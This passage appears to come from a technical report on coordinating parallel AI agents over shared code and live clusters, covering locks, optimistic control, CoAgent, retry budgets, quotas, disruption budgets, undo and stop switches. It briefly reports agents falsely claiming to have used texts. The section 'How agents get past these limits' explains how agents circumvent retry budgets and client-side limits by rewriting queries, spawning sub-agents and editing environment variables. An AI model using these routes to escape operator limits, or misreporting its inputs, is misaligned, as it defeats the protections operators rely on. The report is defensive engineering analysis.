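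| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Agents sharing a folder did slightly worse than a single agent on PaperBench but better on Commit0-Lite, probably because the files and their dependencies in Commit0-Lite are clear from the start, so the manager can divide the work cleanly. Agents working in separate copies of the folder did best on both benchmarks.

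Chance may account for some of these differences. Two CAID runs on the same library passed 8.7 and 34.3 percent of the tests, mainly because the manager assigned a crucial file in only one of them. On PaperBench, CAID cost about twice as much as a single agent and took 15 percent longer. On Commit0-Lite, going from two engineers to four improved the score, but going to eight lowered it.

Git compares lines of text, so it doesn't check whether two changes work together. In the earlier example of a renamed function, the agents edited different files, and Git would have merged their work without reporting a conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases. It merges changes from independent agents and then runs hidden tests on the combined program.

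A language model can do the merging instead, but the benefit is limited. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested parallel agents that didn't know about each other. On complementary tasks, the combined code succeeded 54 percent of the time, whether Git or a model merged it. On contradictory tasks, it succeeded 14 percent of the time with Git and 16 percent with the model. Openly available models gained more from model merging on contradictory tasks, but their best parallel arrangement succeeded only 28 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single hand-off from one agent to another.

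Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that whoever merges the code has to work out from the finished text why each agent wrote what it did, and usually can't. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore proposes checking for conflicts before agents write anything. Each agent declares what it plans to change, and ordinary software checks whether the plans are compatible.

None of this helps much with a live system, such as a Kubernetes cluster that serves customers, because nobody can merge a copy back into it. Some services, such as Neon, can copy a database, but customers keep writing to the original while the agent works on the copy.

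### Locks

In two-phase locking, a program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes. Several programs can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other program from locking it. Each program holds its locks until it finishes, so no other program can change what it has read, and the result is serializable.

An agent holds its locks while it reasons, which can take minutes, and it tends to hold many because it reads widely. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, the canary agent read the settings of the service geo, which locked geo, and the repair agent read the list of services, which locked the list. The repair agent then needed to change geo, and the canary agent needed to add a service to the list, so each waited for the other.

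After about 16 seconds, the system ended this deadlock by cancelling the canary agent's work. The agent started again and immediately had to wait for the repair agent to finish. The canary ended up on the good image, but the run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the agents needed when they took turns.

The system could cancel the work only because the researchers had prepared a way to undo every change. An ordinary lock manager can't reverse a command that has already run on a cluster.

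A system can avoid deadlocks by never letting an agent wait for a lock. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested a version that silently drops any operation that can't get its lock. The measured anomaly never occurred in 300 sessions with GPT-4o, but the dropped operations were never carried out. The paper recommends this method where wasting a model call is worse than missing a contribution.

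Smaller locks would reduce the waiting. Yang and colleagues note that a system could lock single functions instead of whole files, although it would then have more locks to track.

### Checking at the end

Optimistic concurrency control lets programs work on the same data without waiting for each other. Each program records the version of everything it reads and keeps its changes private until it finishes. The system then checks whether any of those versions have changed. If none have, it publishes the program's changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the program starts again.

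*S-Bus* tested a form of this check with four agents that designed a data pipeline together. Each agent wrote one part and read all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 with the check. But the system rejected about 15 saves per trial, while 16 succeeded. Conflicts were so common partly because the agents were working on closely connected parts at the same time.

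Rejections increase when many agents write to the same place. If each attempt fails with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of success within *K* attempts is:

1 − *r*^*K*

With 16 agents writing to one piece of text, *S-Bus* measured a failure rate *r* of 0.856 per attempt. At that rate, an agent needs about seven attempts on average to complete a write, and five attempts are enough only 54 percent of the time. (The paper gives 47 percent, which doesn't match its formula.) A database can repeat a transaction seven times without a noticeable delay, but an agent may need several minutes of reasoning for each attempt.

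The check also can't make the agents agree. In another *S-Bus* experiment, several agents contributed to the same text. When the system made each agent retry until it had saved its contribution, the final text contradicted itself in every trial. When later saves overwrote earlier ones, the text contradicted itself in 85.6 percent of trials, since fewer contributions remained to conflict. A language model judged these texts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

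In the canary case, optimistic control was the slowest method. The canary agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so any repair made its information out of date. It lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds. Live systems add another difficulty because an agent often can't keep its changes private. It has to apply a new setting to the cluster and see what happens before it can decide on the next step.

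### CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair

Locking and optimistic control treat an agent like an ordinary program, which can only wait or start again. But an agent's model can also judge whether a change matters and which of the agent's steps depended on the old value. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent, a software layer between agents and the systems they work on, to use this ability. Every tool call passes through this layer.

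CoAgent assigns the agents a fixed order before any of them start. The agents then run at the same time, but the final result must match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order.

Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. Agent 1 has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 has to set *y* to half of *x*. In that order, *x* becomes 4 and then *y* becomes 2. CoAgent reaches the same result even if agent 2 is faster:

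1. Agent 2 reads *x* as 8 and sets *y* to 4.
2. Agent 1 asks for *y*. The current value is 4, but agent 1 comes earlier in the order and shouldn't see agent 2's change, so CoAgent returns 8.
3. Agent 1 sets *x* to 4.
4. CoAgent notifies agent 2 that *x* has changed, and agent 2 corrects *y* to 2.

Notices go only to agents later in the order. If each agent heard about every change the other made, agent 1 would respond to step 4 by setting *x* to 1, agent 2 would then set *y* to 0.5, and the changes would never stop.

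In the canary case, the repair agent's change to geo triggered a notice to the canary agent. The canary agent read geo again, saw that the change affected only the canary's image, and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, just one second longer than without coordination.

### Old values, undo actions and irreversible steps

CoAgent keeps older values so that it can show them to agents. For files and records, it saves a copy after every change. For things with no file to copy, such as the list of programs running on a machine, it records the output of the listing command after each change. If neither method works, as with an arbitrary database query, CoAgent temporarily undoes the changes of later agents, runs the query and notifies those agents so they can decide whether to make their changes again. On a live system, users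 could notice a setting disappear and return.

Agents' changes take effect immediately, so they sometimes happen in the wrong order. Suppose a service has three copies, and agent 1 should set the number to ten before agent 2 adds two, but agent 2 acts first. CoAgent undoes agent 2's change, applies agent 1's, and then repeats agent 2's, which gives twelve. If agent 2 had instead set the number to six, CoAgent would leave it at six, because agent 2's setting would have replaced agent 1's in the correct order.

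CoAgent has to prepare to undo a change before the agent makes it, because the change may destroy the information needed to reverse it. Every tool that changes something therefore has one part that saves what the undo will need, one that makes the change, and one that can restore the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents. Restoring the earlier state can't help customers whose requests failed in the meantime.

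Some actions, such as emailing a customer or making a payment, can't be undone. The tool's builder has to mark these in advance. CoAgent refuses a marked call until every agent earlier in the order has finished, then notifies the agent that it may proceed. By then, no earlier agent can change the information the action depends on. This is safe but can be slow, since the last of ten agents would have to wait for the other nine.

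Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable in the chosen order. They assume that each agent would succeed if it worked alone, that every action goes through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and changes, and that agents respond correctly to notices. The order can be arbitrary, so the tasks have to make sense in any order unless someone tells the system otherwise, for example that a backup must happen before an upgrade.

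### What the experiment measured

The researchers compared five ways of running the ten pairs of tasks described earlier, with ten trials per pair for each method.

| Method | Correct result | Speed relative to taking turns | Token cost relative to taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | reference | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | about 1.5× | about 1× |
| Locking | much more often than without coordination | 1.04× | substantially higher |
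| Optimistic control | much more often than without coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | about 5% below taking turns | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic concurrency control discarded an agent's work an average of 0.95 times per trial. Both methods lost nearly all the time savings from running agents in parallel, while CoAgent kept most of them.

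The researchers built a conflict into every pair, so the 13 percent figure does not generalize to ordinary work. The disadvantages of locking and optimistic control would shrink if conflicts were rare. Each trial involved only two agents, both running on the same small DeepSeek model.

In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, an agent misjudged how a notice affected the task. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make this mistake less often, which is plausible but untested. Such mistakes would matter more in a larger system. If agents independently misjudged 5 percent of notices, a run with 20 notices would have a 64 percent chance of at least one mistake.

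CoAgent also needs tools whose effects it can know in advance. Many agents work through a command line, where a single command can read or change almost anything. A separate agent, called ToolSmith, turns such commands into tools that declare their effects and include an undo. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which could make changes, and it found a way to undo all 12. The agent that used these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for one that used the command line directly. This test used a larger DeepSeek model and one working agent at a time, so it shows that building the tools is practical but not how well they coordinate several agents.

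### Reads that the coordinator can't see

Any system that checks for outdated information needs a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* builds this record automatically by logging every request for a piece of shared text. But an agent can also rely on text it read ten steps ago that is still in its context. It sends no new request, so the coordinator logs nothing at that step.

The *S-Bus* paper examined 8,400 steps by agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In 73.9 percent of cases where an agent relied on a piece of shared text, it had not requested that text in the same step. The share ranged from 51 to 84 percent across types of task. The researcher counted an agent as relying on a text if its output contained the text's name, so the count includes mere mentions and misses references that don't use the name.

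Lyu and colleagues cite this figure as a weakness of *S-Bus*, but much of the gap closes if the system keeps its log for the whole session, because the log then still holds the request from ten steps ago and the version the agent received. A session-long log covered 99.8 percent of the texts that agents reported using. That figure is too high, though, because agents claimed to have used texts they hadn't. A human reviewer rejected about half of the claims in a sample. The paper concludes that the log covers less than 70 percent of the texts that actually influenced the agents.

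A longer log can also make the coordinator reject good work. The log shows what an agent has read but not what it still relies on, so a change to something irrelevant can trigger a rejection. CoAgent handles this better because an agent can ignore a notice that doesn't matter. But CoAgent can't send a notice about information that reached the agent by another route, such as a message from a colleague or a tool that doesn't go through CoAgent. People and other software can also change the system without CoAgent detecting it.

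### What large coding projects kept

Two companies have described how they coordinated many coding agents on projects lasting a week or more. Both sell coding agents, and neither ran a controlled comparison, but both openly describe what went wrong.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

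Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and there was no manager. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved no more than one.

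Carlini solved this by using the agents' compiler for a small random selection of the kernel's files and GCC, an established compiler, for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug had to involve the selected files. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had much larger groups of agents build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents at first had equal status and chose tasks from a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without a lock. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that better prompts didn't help.

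Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

In the final design, planner agents divide up the project and hand parts of it to further planners. Each worker agent completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with each other. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

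Lin also removed two safeguards. The first was an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, which became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The second was a requirement that every commit be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could stop all the agents, and many of them then tried to fix it at once and interfered with each other. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

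Geng and Neubig's results suggest that central review improves quality in smaller groups. On eight libraries, the pass rate was 60.2 percent when the manager reviewed every round of work and 55.1 percent when engineers checked their own, but the manager's review made runs about 64 percent longer. Cursor could give up some quality for speed because nobody was using the browser yet. An agent that changes a live cluster can't count on fixing its errors before they reach customers.

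Both projects also changed things other than their coordination methods. Cursor switched to newer models, so some of the improvement may have come from those. Still, both projects ended up giving each agent its own copy of the code and made the most progress when they could divide the work into largely independent tasks.

### Leases, approvals and repeated actions

*Loop Engineering* describes a different arrangement at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. Five agents plan changes, write code, review it, release it to a test environment and check the records afterwards. Each one reads the current state from GitHub, does its part and records the result there, without messaging the other agents.

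Before an agent works on an item, it takes out a lease, which is a claim that expires after a set time. An agent that crashes or forgets to release its claim therefore can't block the others forever, as it could with Cursor's locks. But the lease is only a record that the agents agree to respect, so two agents could both see that an item is free and start on it at the same moment.

Each approval applies to one exact version of the code. If anyone changes the code after a person has approved a release, the approval and the earlier test results are no longer valid. This guards against stale reads by both reviewers and agents, but the code can still change in the short gap between checking the version and acting on it.

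The system also labels each action with the work item, the stage and the version of the code. Like an idempotency key, the label stays the same when an agent retries, so the agent can check whether the action has already happened.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. The researchers, who all work for MewDesign, examined 50 records from less than three days of work. Five proposed changes reached a test release, of which three went ahead and two stopped. In one case, a new change arrived after approval, and the system did not reuse the old approval and test results, as intended. The researchers did not compare the arrangement with another method or interrupt agents deliberately to test whether the leases and labels would prevent duplicate work.

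## Limits that the infrastructure can enforce

Leases and notices work only if agents respect them. Databases, clusters and the software in front of them can also refuse a request or hold back a change, whatever the agent intended. Some limits restrict load, and others restrict changes to the system. Nearly all predate AI agents, so the evidence for them comes mostly from their use with conventional clients.

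### Waiting before a retry

AWS provides software libraries that call its services and retry failed requests automatically. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the wait before each retry as:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, *base* × 2^*n*)

Here *n* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The doubling is called exponential backoff, and the random factor is the jitter. The base is one second if the service refused the request because the client was sending too many, and 50 milliseconds for errors that usually pass quickly, such as a lost connection.

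If a service refuses 1,000 clients at once, they would all retry together one second later unless jitter spread their first retries evenly over that second. If those fail too, the second retries arrive at no more than about 500 a second. The short base of 50 milliseconds gives much less protection, because 1,000 retries in that time arrive at a rate of 20,000 a second. AWS's libraries use the short base for timeouts, even though overload often causes them.

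Backoff and jitter keep clients that fail together from retrying together, but they don't limit the number of retries. If 700 new requests arrive every second and each can be retried twice, a long outage can still raise the load to 2,100 requests a second, however long each client waits.

### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A retry budget limits the total number of retries, which weakens the feedback loop behind a retry storm. In AWS's libraries, each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 5 tokens if the service refused the request because of excess traffic, and 14 after most other temporary errors. A successful retry restores the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one token. A client without enough tokens stops retrying and reports errors immediately. In a complete outage that causes 14-token errors, a client with 500 tokens can retry 35 times.

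AWS says the budget starts to drain when about 22 percent of requests keep failing with such errors. That figure matches a calculation in which every attempt fails independently. If the same requests fail at all three attempts, perhaps because they all need one broken server, each request uses 28 tokens, and a failure rate of about 3.4 percent is enough to drain the budget.

This version of the budget became the default on 10 November 2026, according to AWS. Some older versions of the libraries had no standard budget and kept retrying at full rate during an outage.

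Google's *Handling Overload* describes a simpler rule, under which a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10 percent of its requests. With up to three attempts per request, an outage can nearly triple the load, but the rule limits the increase to a factor of about 1.1. For a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second, the formula of Huang and colleagues then gives an upper limit for the stable state of about 900 requests a second instead of 333.

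Both companies also try to limit retries to one layer of software. AWS calculates that five layers with three attempts each would multiply the load on a database by 243. At Google, only the layer directly above the overloaded one retries. If its retries fail, it passes up an error that means "overloaded; don't retry".

A circuit breaker is stricter than a retry budget. Once errors pass a threshold, the client stops all calls to the service, including first attempts. This ends the retry loop, but AWS prefers budgets because a breaker adds a second mode of behavior that is hard to test, and it can considerably lengthen recovery.

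### Refusing work at the server

Limiting the length of a queue breaks the loop in which long waits cause timeouts and timeouts cause retries. In the AWS simulation described earlier, a service recovered from a surge when its queue could hold 35 requests but not when it could hold 150. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of workers, and Gmail's servers often have no queue at all. A server can also answer the newest requests first, since whoever sent the oldest ones has probably given up.

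Load shedding as the server nears its limit protects against both the retry loop and cascading failures. In a talk published by InfoQ, Netflix engineers describe a typical use for when a live programme stalls and many viewers refresh at once, as there may not be enough spare servers to add.

Google found that refusing a request for a simple memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it, so refusals alone can overload a server. Google's clients therefore limit their own requests. Each client compares how many requests it attempted in the last two minutes with how many the server accepted. If the ratio exceeds two to one, the client starts dropping requests at random without sending them.

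Serving first attempts before retries can end a storm without refusing anyone. The server in the first overload example can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones and 700 retries. If it answers the new ones first, all 700 succeed in time and none causes a retry. Its remaining capacity of 300 requests a second goes to the old retries until none are left.

Google treats retries like any other request instead of giving first attempts priority. In a large data centre, a retry usually reaches a different server, which may have spare capacity. Equal treatment makes sense while only a few servers are overloaded, but giving first attempts priority helps when all of them are. Slides from a 2018 talk, published by the computing association USENIX, suggest labelling each request as a first attempt or a retry so that the server can choose which to drop.

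### How agents get past these limits

Most of these controls depend on recognizing retries. When an agent rewrites a failed query, the new version looks like a first attempt, and its attempt count resets to zero. A server that favours first attempts would then serve an agent's fifth version of a query before another client's first retry.

When the retry budget is empty, the library returns errors immediately instead of retrying, so an agent's own loop can act sooner, and the budget never delays a new request. AWS dealt with a similar problem in programs that check for new messages in a tight loop by making the library wait before it returns the error, even when the budget is empty. It offers no such delay for agents in general. An optional "adaptive" mode can slow first attempts, and AWS mentions AI workloads that call a single operation at high volume as a possible use. But the mode slows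 everything the client sends, so if one database table is refusing requests, the client's requests to other tables slow down too.

Running sub-agents in separate processes multiplies the retry budget, because AWS's libraries don't share tokens between processes. Twenty such sub-agents can send 700 retries in an outage where one could send 35. An agent that starts a new process for every command gets a full budget each time. Google warns that its client-side refusals work poorly for clients that send requests only occasionally, because they know little about the server's recent state. A sub-agent that sends one burst of requests and then exits has the same problem.

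An agent may also be able to change a limit set in the client. AWS's libraries, for example, let users raise the maximum number of attempts through an environment variable or in code, and many agents can edit both. A client-side limit is therefore only a default, and enforcing it requires a server or a gateway that the agent can't bypass.

Refusing an agent's query may make things worse if the agent responds with a broader query or several parallel ones. Charapko and colleagues point out that software at the edge of a database can't determine whether a refusal will make an agent back off or escalate.

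### Limits per task and per owner

A limit is harder to avoid when it applies to a task or an owner rather than a connection. Google gives each internal customer of a service a quota and, when the whole service is overloaded, rejects requests only from customers who have exceeded theirs. It measures quotas in processor time rather than number of requests, because some requests take much more work than others. This measure suits agents well because a query that an agent rewrites may still count as one request but take a hundred times as much work.

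A task limit could work the same way. Suppose a user's question comes with 60 seconds of database processor time. The main agent and all its sub-agents share those 60 seconds, so rewriting a query or splitting it into twenty gives them no extra time.

For this, every query has to carry an identifier for the task it came from, as it does in the simulated agent that Charapko and colleagues propose. Google's systems already do something similar. They label each request with one of four levels of importance, and any further requests it causes inherit that level. The software that executes an agent's tool calls should attach the task identifier, because a model might leave it out or make one up. The server also has to check who issued the identifier.

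An agent that has used up its allowance for one task could still open another. A limit per owner covers this case by counting the combined use of all tasks belonging to one team or customer. The owner has to be identifiable, which is difficult when agents act through an engineer's account, so each agent needs its own account, linked to whoever is responsible for it.

Quotas for agents may need a larger safety margin than quotas for people. In Google's example, a service has 10,000 processors, but the quotas of its four largest customers add up to 13,000. This works because the customers are unlikely to reach their limits together. Agents that run on similar models and respond to the same alert might reach theirs together, though nobody appears to have measured this.

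### When two protections work against each other

Charapko and colleagues simulated a database with two protections. Admission control refuses requests at the edge when the load is high, and an execution control system further inside divides tickets between short and long queries. Five seconds into the run, the load jumped. The execution control system could have handled the jump alone after a short adjustment, but admission control reacted immediately and dropped short and long queries alike. This removed so much work that the execution control system couldn't adjust. The database completed fewer short queries than it would have without admission control until the load fell.

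This failure ended with the surge, so it wasn't metastable. The result is preliminary and involved no agents. But it resembles real incidents in this report, such as the one at GitHub in which a safeguard for database copies slowed the whole cluster during a repair.

A test of either protection alone would have missed the problem, so engineers have to test them together. That takes work, since eight protections make 28 pairs. Simulation helps because engineers can replay the same surge against each combination. On real systems, Google tests its web search clusters beyond their rated capacity, according to its *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Google also advises regularly running a few servers near overload, because code that seldom runs often doesn't work. When the clients are agents, simulations should include some that change their requests after a refusal.

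### Limiting how much can change at once

Load limits don't stop an agent from removing a server with a single command that adds little load. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change by applying it to a few machines first and to more only if those stay healthy. Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. At OpenAI, cached addresses hid the damage while the rollout continued, and Azure's faulty settings passed every health check because the servers crashed only later. The control plane also has to enforce the stages, or an agent can skip them by changing every machine directly.

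A second limit caps the share of a fleet that automation may take out of service at once. The cap has to apply to all agents combined, because three agents that may each remove 10 percent of the servers can together remove 30 percent without breaking any rule. AWS promised such a cap for its load balancers after its October outage.

Kubernetes has such a cap for each application, called a disruption budget. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of an application with three copies on three machines and a budget that requires two to be available. To restart the first machine, an administrator requests the eviction of its copy, and Kubernetes evicts it and starts a replacement elsewhere. If the administrator tries to empty a second machine before the replacement is ready, Kubernetes rejects the request. Crashes also count against the budget, although the budget can't prevent them.

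This would have helped the online shop at the start of this report, where a repair agent restarted one of three database copies and a cost-saving agent switched off another. With a budget that required two running copies, the infrastructure would have refused the second agent's request, even if that agent didn't know about the repair and had outdated load figures.

But the budget applies only to evictions. According to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting a copy or the whole application directly bypasses it, and software updates follow separate rules. A cost-saving agent might well avoid the check too, by reducing the number of copies the application is supposed to have. To enforce the budget, an operator has to let agents request evictions but deny them the commands that bypass it.

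### One writer at a time, and time to settle

A single-writer lease gives one agent at a time the right to change something. The system being changed can enforce the lease by checking it at every write. Suppose each new lease has a higher number than the last. If an agent with lease 7 pauses for too long and another receives lease 8, the system refuses any later write under lease 7. AWS's delayed Enactor checked its plan only once, before it started, so an old plan could replace a new one.

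A cooling-off period temporarily blocks further changes to a resource that has just been changed, so that one repair can take effect before another agent judges the result. This breaks the loop in which controllers undo each other's work. The period has to be longer than the slowest repair, for the same reason that the gaming platform's manager had to delay its sleep commands. Delaying only changes that remove capacity is safer, since an overloaded service may need extra servers immediately.

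### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an agent system that repairs Kubernetes applications and takes back repairs that don't help. It scores how bad the system's state is:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher after the commands run than it was before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while a machine is out of use and then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, an attempt to install a new image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to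 15.

Ordinary software blocks any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with a reversible one. For instance, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. A lock lets only one of the system's agents make changes at a time.

Chen and colleagues prove from these rules that severity after any number of repair attempts is never higher than it was when the fault was detected. A successful repair can't raise it, and a failed one has no lasting effect.

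They tested the value of undo on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |

Retrying barely helped when each attempt started from the mess left by the last one. The best competing agent with the same model solved six problems, in under four minutes on average. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. Some of that success is artificial, because in eight ITBench problems STRATUS restarted failing programs one by one, and the benchmark's faults disappeared after a restart.

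GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one would probably find the right repair on its first attempt more often, so undo would help less.

The guarantee covers only the states before and after a repair, but customers also experience the 18 states in between. It depends on alerts detecting the harm before the repair ends, which they wouldn't have done for Azure's delayed crashes. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system, but a new fault could raise severity at any time, and a surge in traffic could make a good repair look bad.

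Chen and colleagues state that their method has no concurrency control, and the lock covers only STRATUS's own agents. If another team's agent corrects a setting that STRATUS has also changed, a later undo would restore the old value and erase the correction, causing a lost update. When several teams run agents on the same cluster, the cluster itself has to provide the lock.

Later work has taken up the idea but has not settled how well it works in live systems. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* (2025) mentions an "undo button" for agents. The November 2026 review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* finds that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

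### Switching the automation off

Operators need a working way to undo changes and a working stop switch before a failure begins. During the October outage, AWS engineers stopped the DNS automation worldwide and turned off the automatic failover that was removing healthy capacity. At OpenAI, engineers knew within minutes what to remove but couldn't reach the overloaded control plane. A stop switch should therefore not depend on the system it protects. For agents, it should also revoke their permission to make changes, because a message asking them to stop works only if they read it and comply.

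Stopping an agent also has risks. The agent may be halfway through a repair, having removed some servers but not yet ordered their replacements. A service that relies on an agent to add servers every morning could also fail the next day, although DynamoDB kept running without its DNS automation.

### What the limits cost and who sets them

Most of these controls slow some part of recovery. After an outage, a client with an empty AWS retry budget needs 14 requests to succeed on the first try before it can make one ordinary retry, so its users see errors that a retry would have prevented. Microsoft's precautions after its Azure outage also made customers' changes take several times longer at first.

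These limits also leave capacity idle. Google says simple rate limits are likely to do this, and a disruption budget needs spare machines. In the Kubernetes example, the second machine ends up holding two of the three copies. Kubernetes evicts one, but there is no room for its replacement, so the update stops until someone adds a machine.

Sometimes a limit blocks the repair that would end an emergency. By default, Kubernetes waits for an application's copies to become healthy before it lets an administrator empty the machine they run on, which may never happen if the application is broken. Its documentation recommends a setting that lets administrators evict unhealthy copies. Other limits also need an override, and a person should control it, because limits that an agent can lift under pressure don't effectively constrain it.

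Different owners will want different limits. In Kubernetes, the people who run an application can use a disruption budget to specify how many copies they need, and the people who run the cluster use tools that respect it. The two groups may know little about each other's work, so the arrangement should also suit agents from different teams. However, an owner who permits no disruption at all can delay maintenance for everyone.

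Setting priorities causes similar disputes, because every team has a reason to call its own agent's work critical. Brooker notes that many systems have no clear order of priority, or have one that the business doesn't want to accept. Charapko recommends shedding load before it reaches a database but leaves open what to drop and when.

A company's management can set limits across all of its own infrastructure, but when agents act across several companies, each provider can enforce limits only on its own systems. AWS, for example, can refuse a customer's requests and ship sensible defaults, but customers can change those defaults. If an agent moves traffic between two cloud providers, either provider can limit the traffic it accepts, but neither can cap the total amount the agent moves.

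## Whether aligning each agent is enough

Most safety research aims to align a single AI system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as ensuring that a system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A cluster might still fail even if every agent on it is aligned, and how likely that is depends on how broadly "aligned" is defined.

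In the narrowest sense, an aligned agent is faithful, meaning it does its assigned task as its principal intended. A considerate agent also tries to avoid harming the whole system, as far as it can tell, which is roughly what people hope for from per-agent alignment. A best-responding agent goes further and chooses the best action given what all the other agents do.

### Faithful agents with correct information

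Both agents in the canary case were faithful, but they still left a canary on a bad image. One had acted on a value that soon went out of date, so correct information might have been enough to prevent this.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with two simulated servers. The researchers told each agent to complete its own job. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Every agent received a correct record showing that A had just served a request, then chose a server without seeing the others' choices.

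Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a moderate amount of reasoning, sent nearly every request to A. This left B idle, and their groups completed about 6.0 jobs. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server, and its groups completed 4.9. Nine agents that each independently picked A with a probability of 74 percent would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

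For most of the agents, choosing A was a sensible use of correct evidence. The loss came from making that same choice nine times, and it also depended on scarcity. In further tests with two of the models, sending everything to A wasted nothing when only six jobs were left or when the agents had a second round to finish.

### A restart that only one agent should make

These agents cared only about their own jobs, but agents that care about the whole system can fail in a similar way. In a small invented game, two agents watch over the same failing service, and both want only what is best for it. One restart fixes the service, but two restarts at once corrupt its data.

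| | Agent 2 restarts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restarts | −10 | +5 |
| Agent 1 waits | +5 | 0 |

The agents run the same program on the same information and can't communicate, so nothing tells them apart. The most they can do is follow the same policy, which is to restart with some probability *p*. Exactly one agent restarts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both do with probability *p*². The average result is:

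value = 5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*² = 10*p* − 20*p*²

This is highest where its slope, 10 − 40*p*, is zero, which gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. Under that policy, exactly one agent restarts the service 37.5 percent of the time and both do 6.25 percent of the time. Neither does the other 56.25 percent of the time, so two agents with identical, entirely good aims leave the service down more often than not.

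The rule "agent 1 restarts" is worth 5 every time, four times as much. So shared goals aren't enough on their own, but adding a very small convention can be. To follow it, the agents need only a way to tell which of them is agent 1, not better values or reasoning.

Such a rule fails if agent 1 has crashed. But if agent 2 is alone and follows the policy of restarting a quarter of the time, it still averages only 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. The rule is therefore better than that policy unless agent 1 is missing more than 75 percent of the time.

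The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied problems of this kind in their team theory, set out in a 1972 book. They defined a team as a group whose members share a goal but have different information, and looked for the rule each member should follow so that the rules work well together. Members can follow different rules, so a designer can decide in advance that one agent will restart after a failure and the other will wait. A company that runs many copies of one agent with the same instructions gives up that option, often without noticing.

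A convention helps only if everyone follows the same one. Hammond and colleagues had pairs of GPT-3.5 models drive simulated cars as an ambulance approached from behind. Ordinary models blocked the ambulance in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian conventions (pull over to the left), the pair blocked it in 31 of 40. The models are old and the mismatch was deliberate, but two teams that each write a sensible restart rule for their own agent could create the same kind of conflict.

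### Models that share a goal

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four agents the common goal of having about a third of their members take part in an activity. Each agent decided whether to take part, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and one third. If every agent took part at random with probability 1/3, the average loss would be 0.056.

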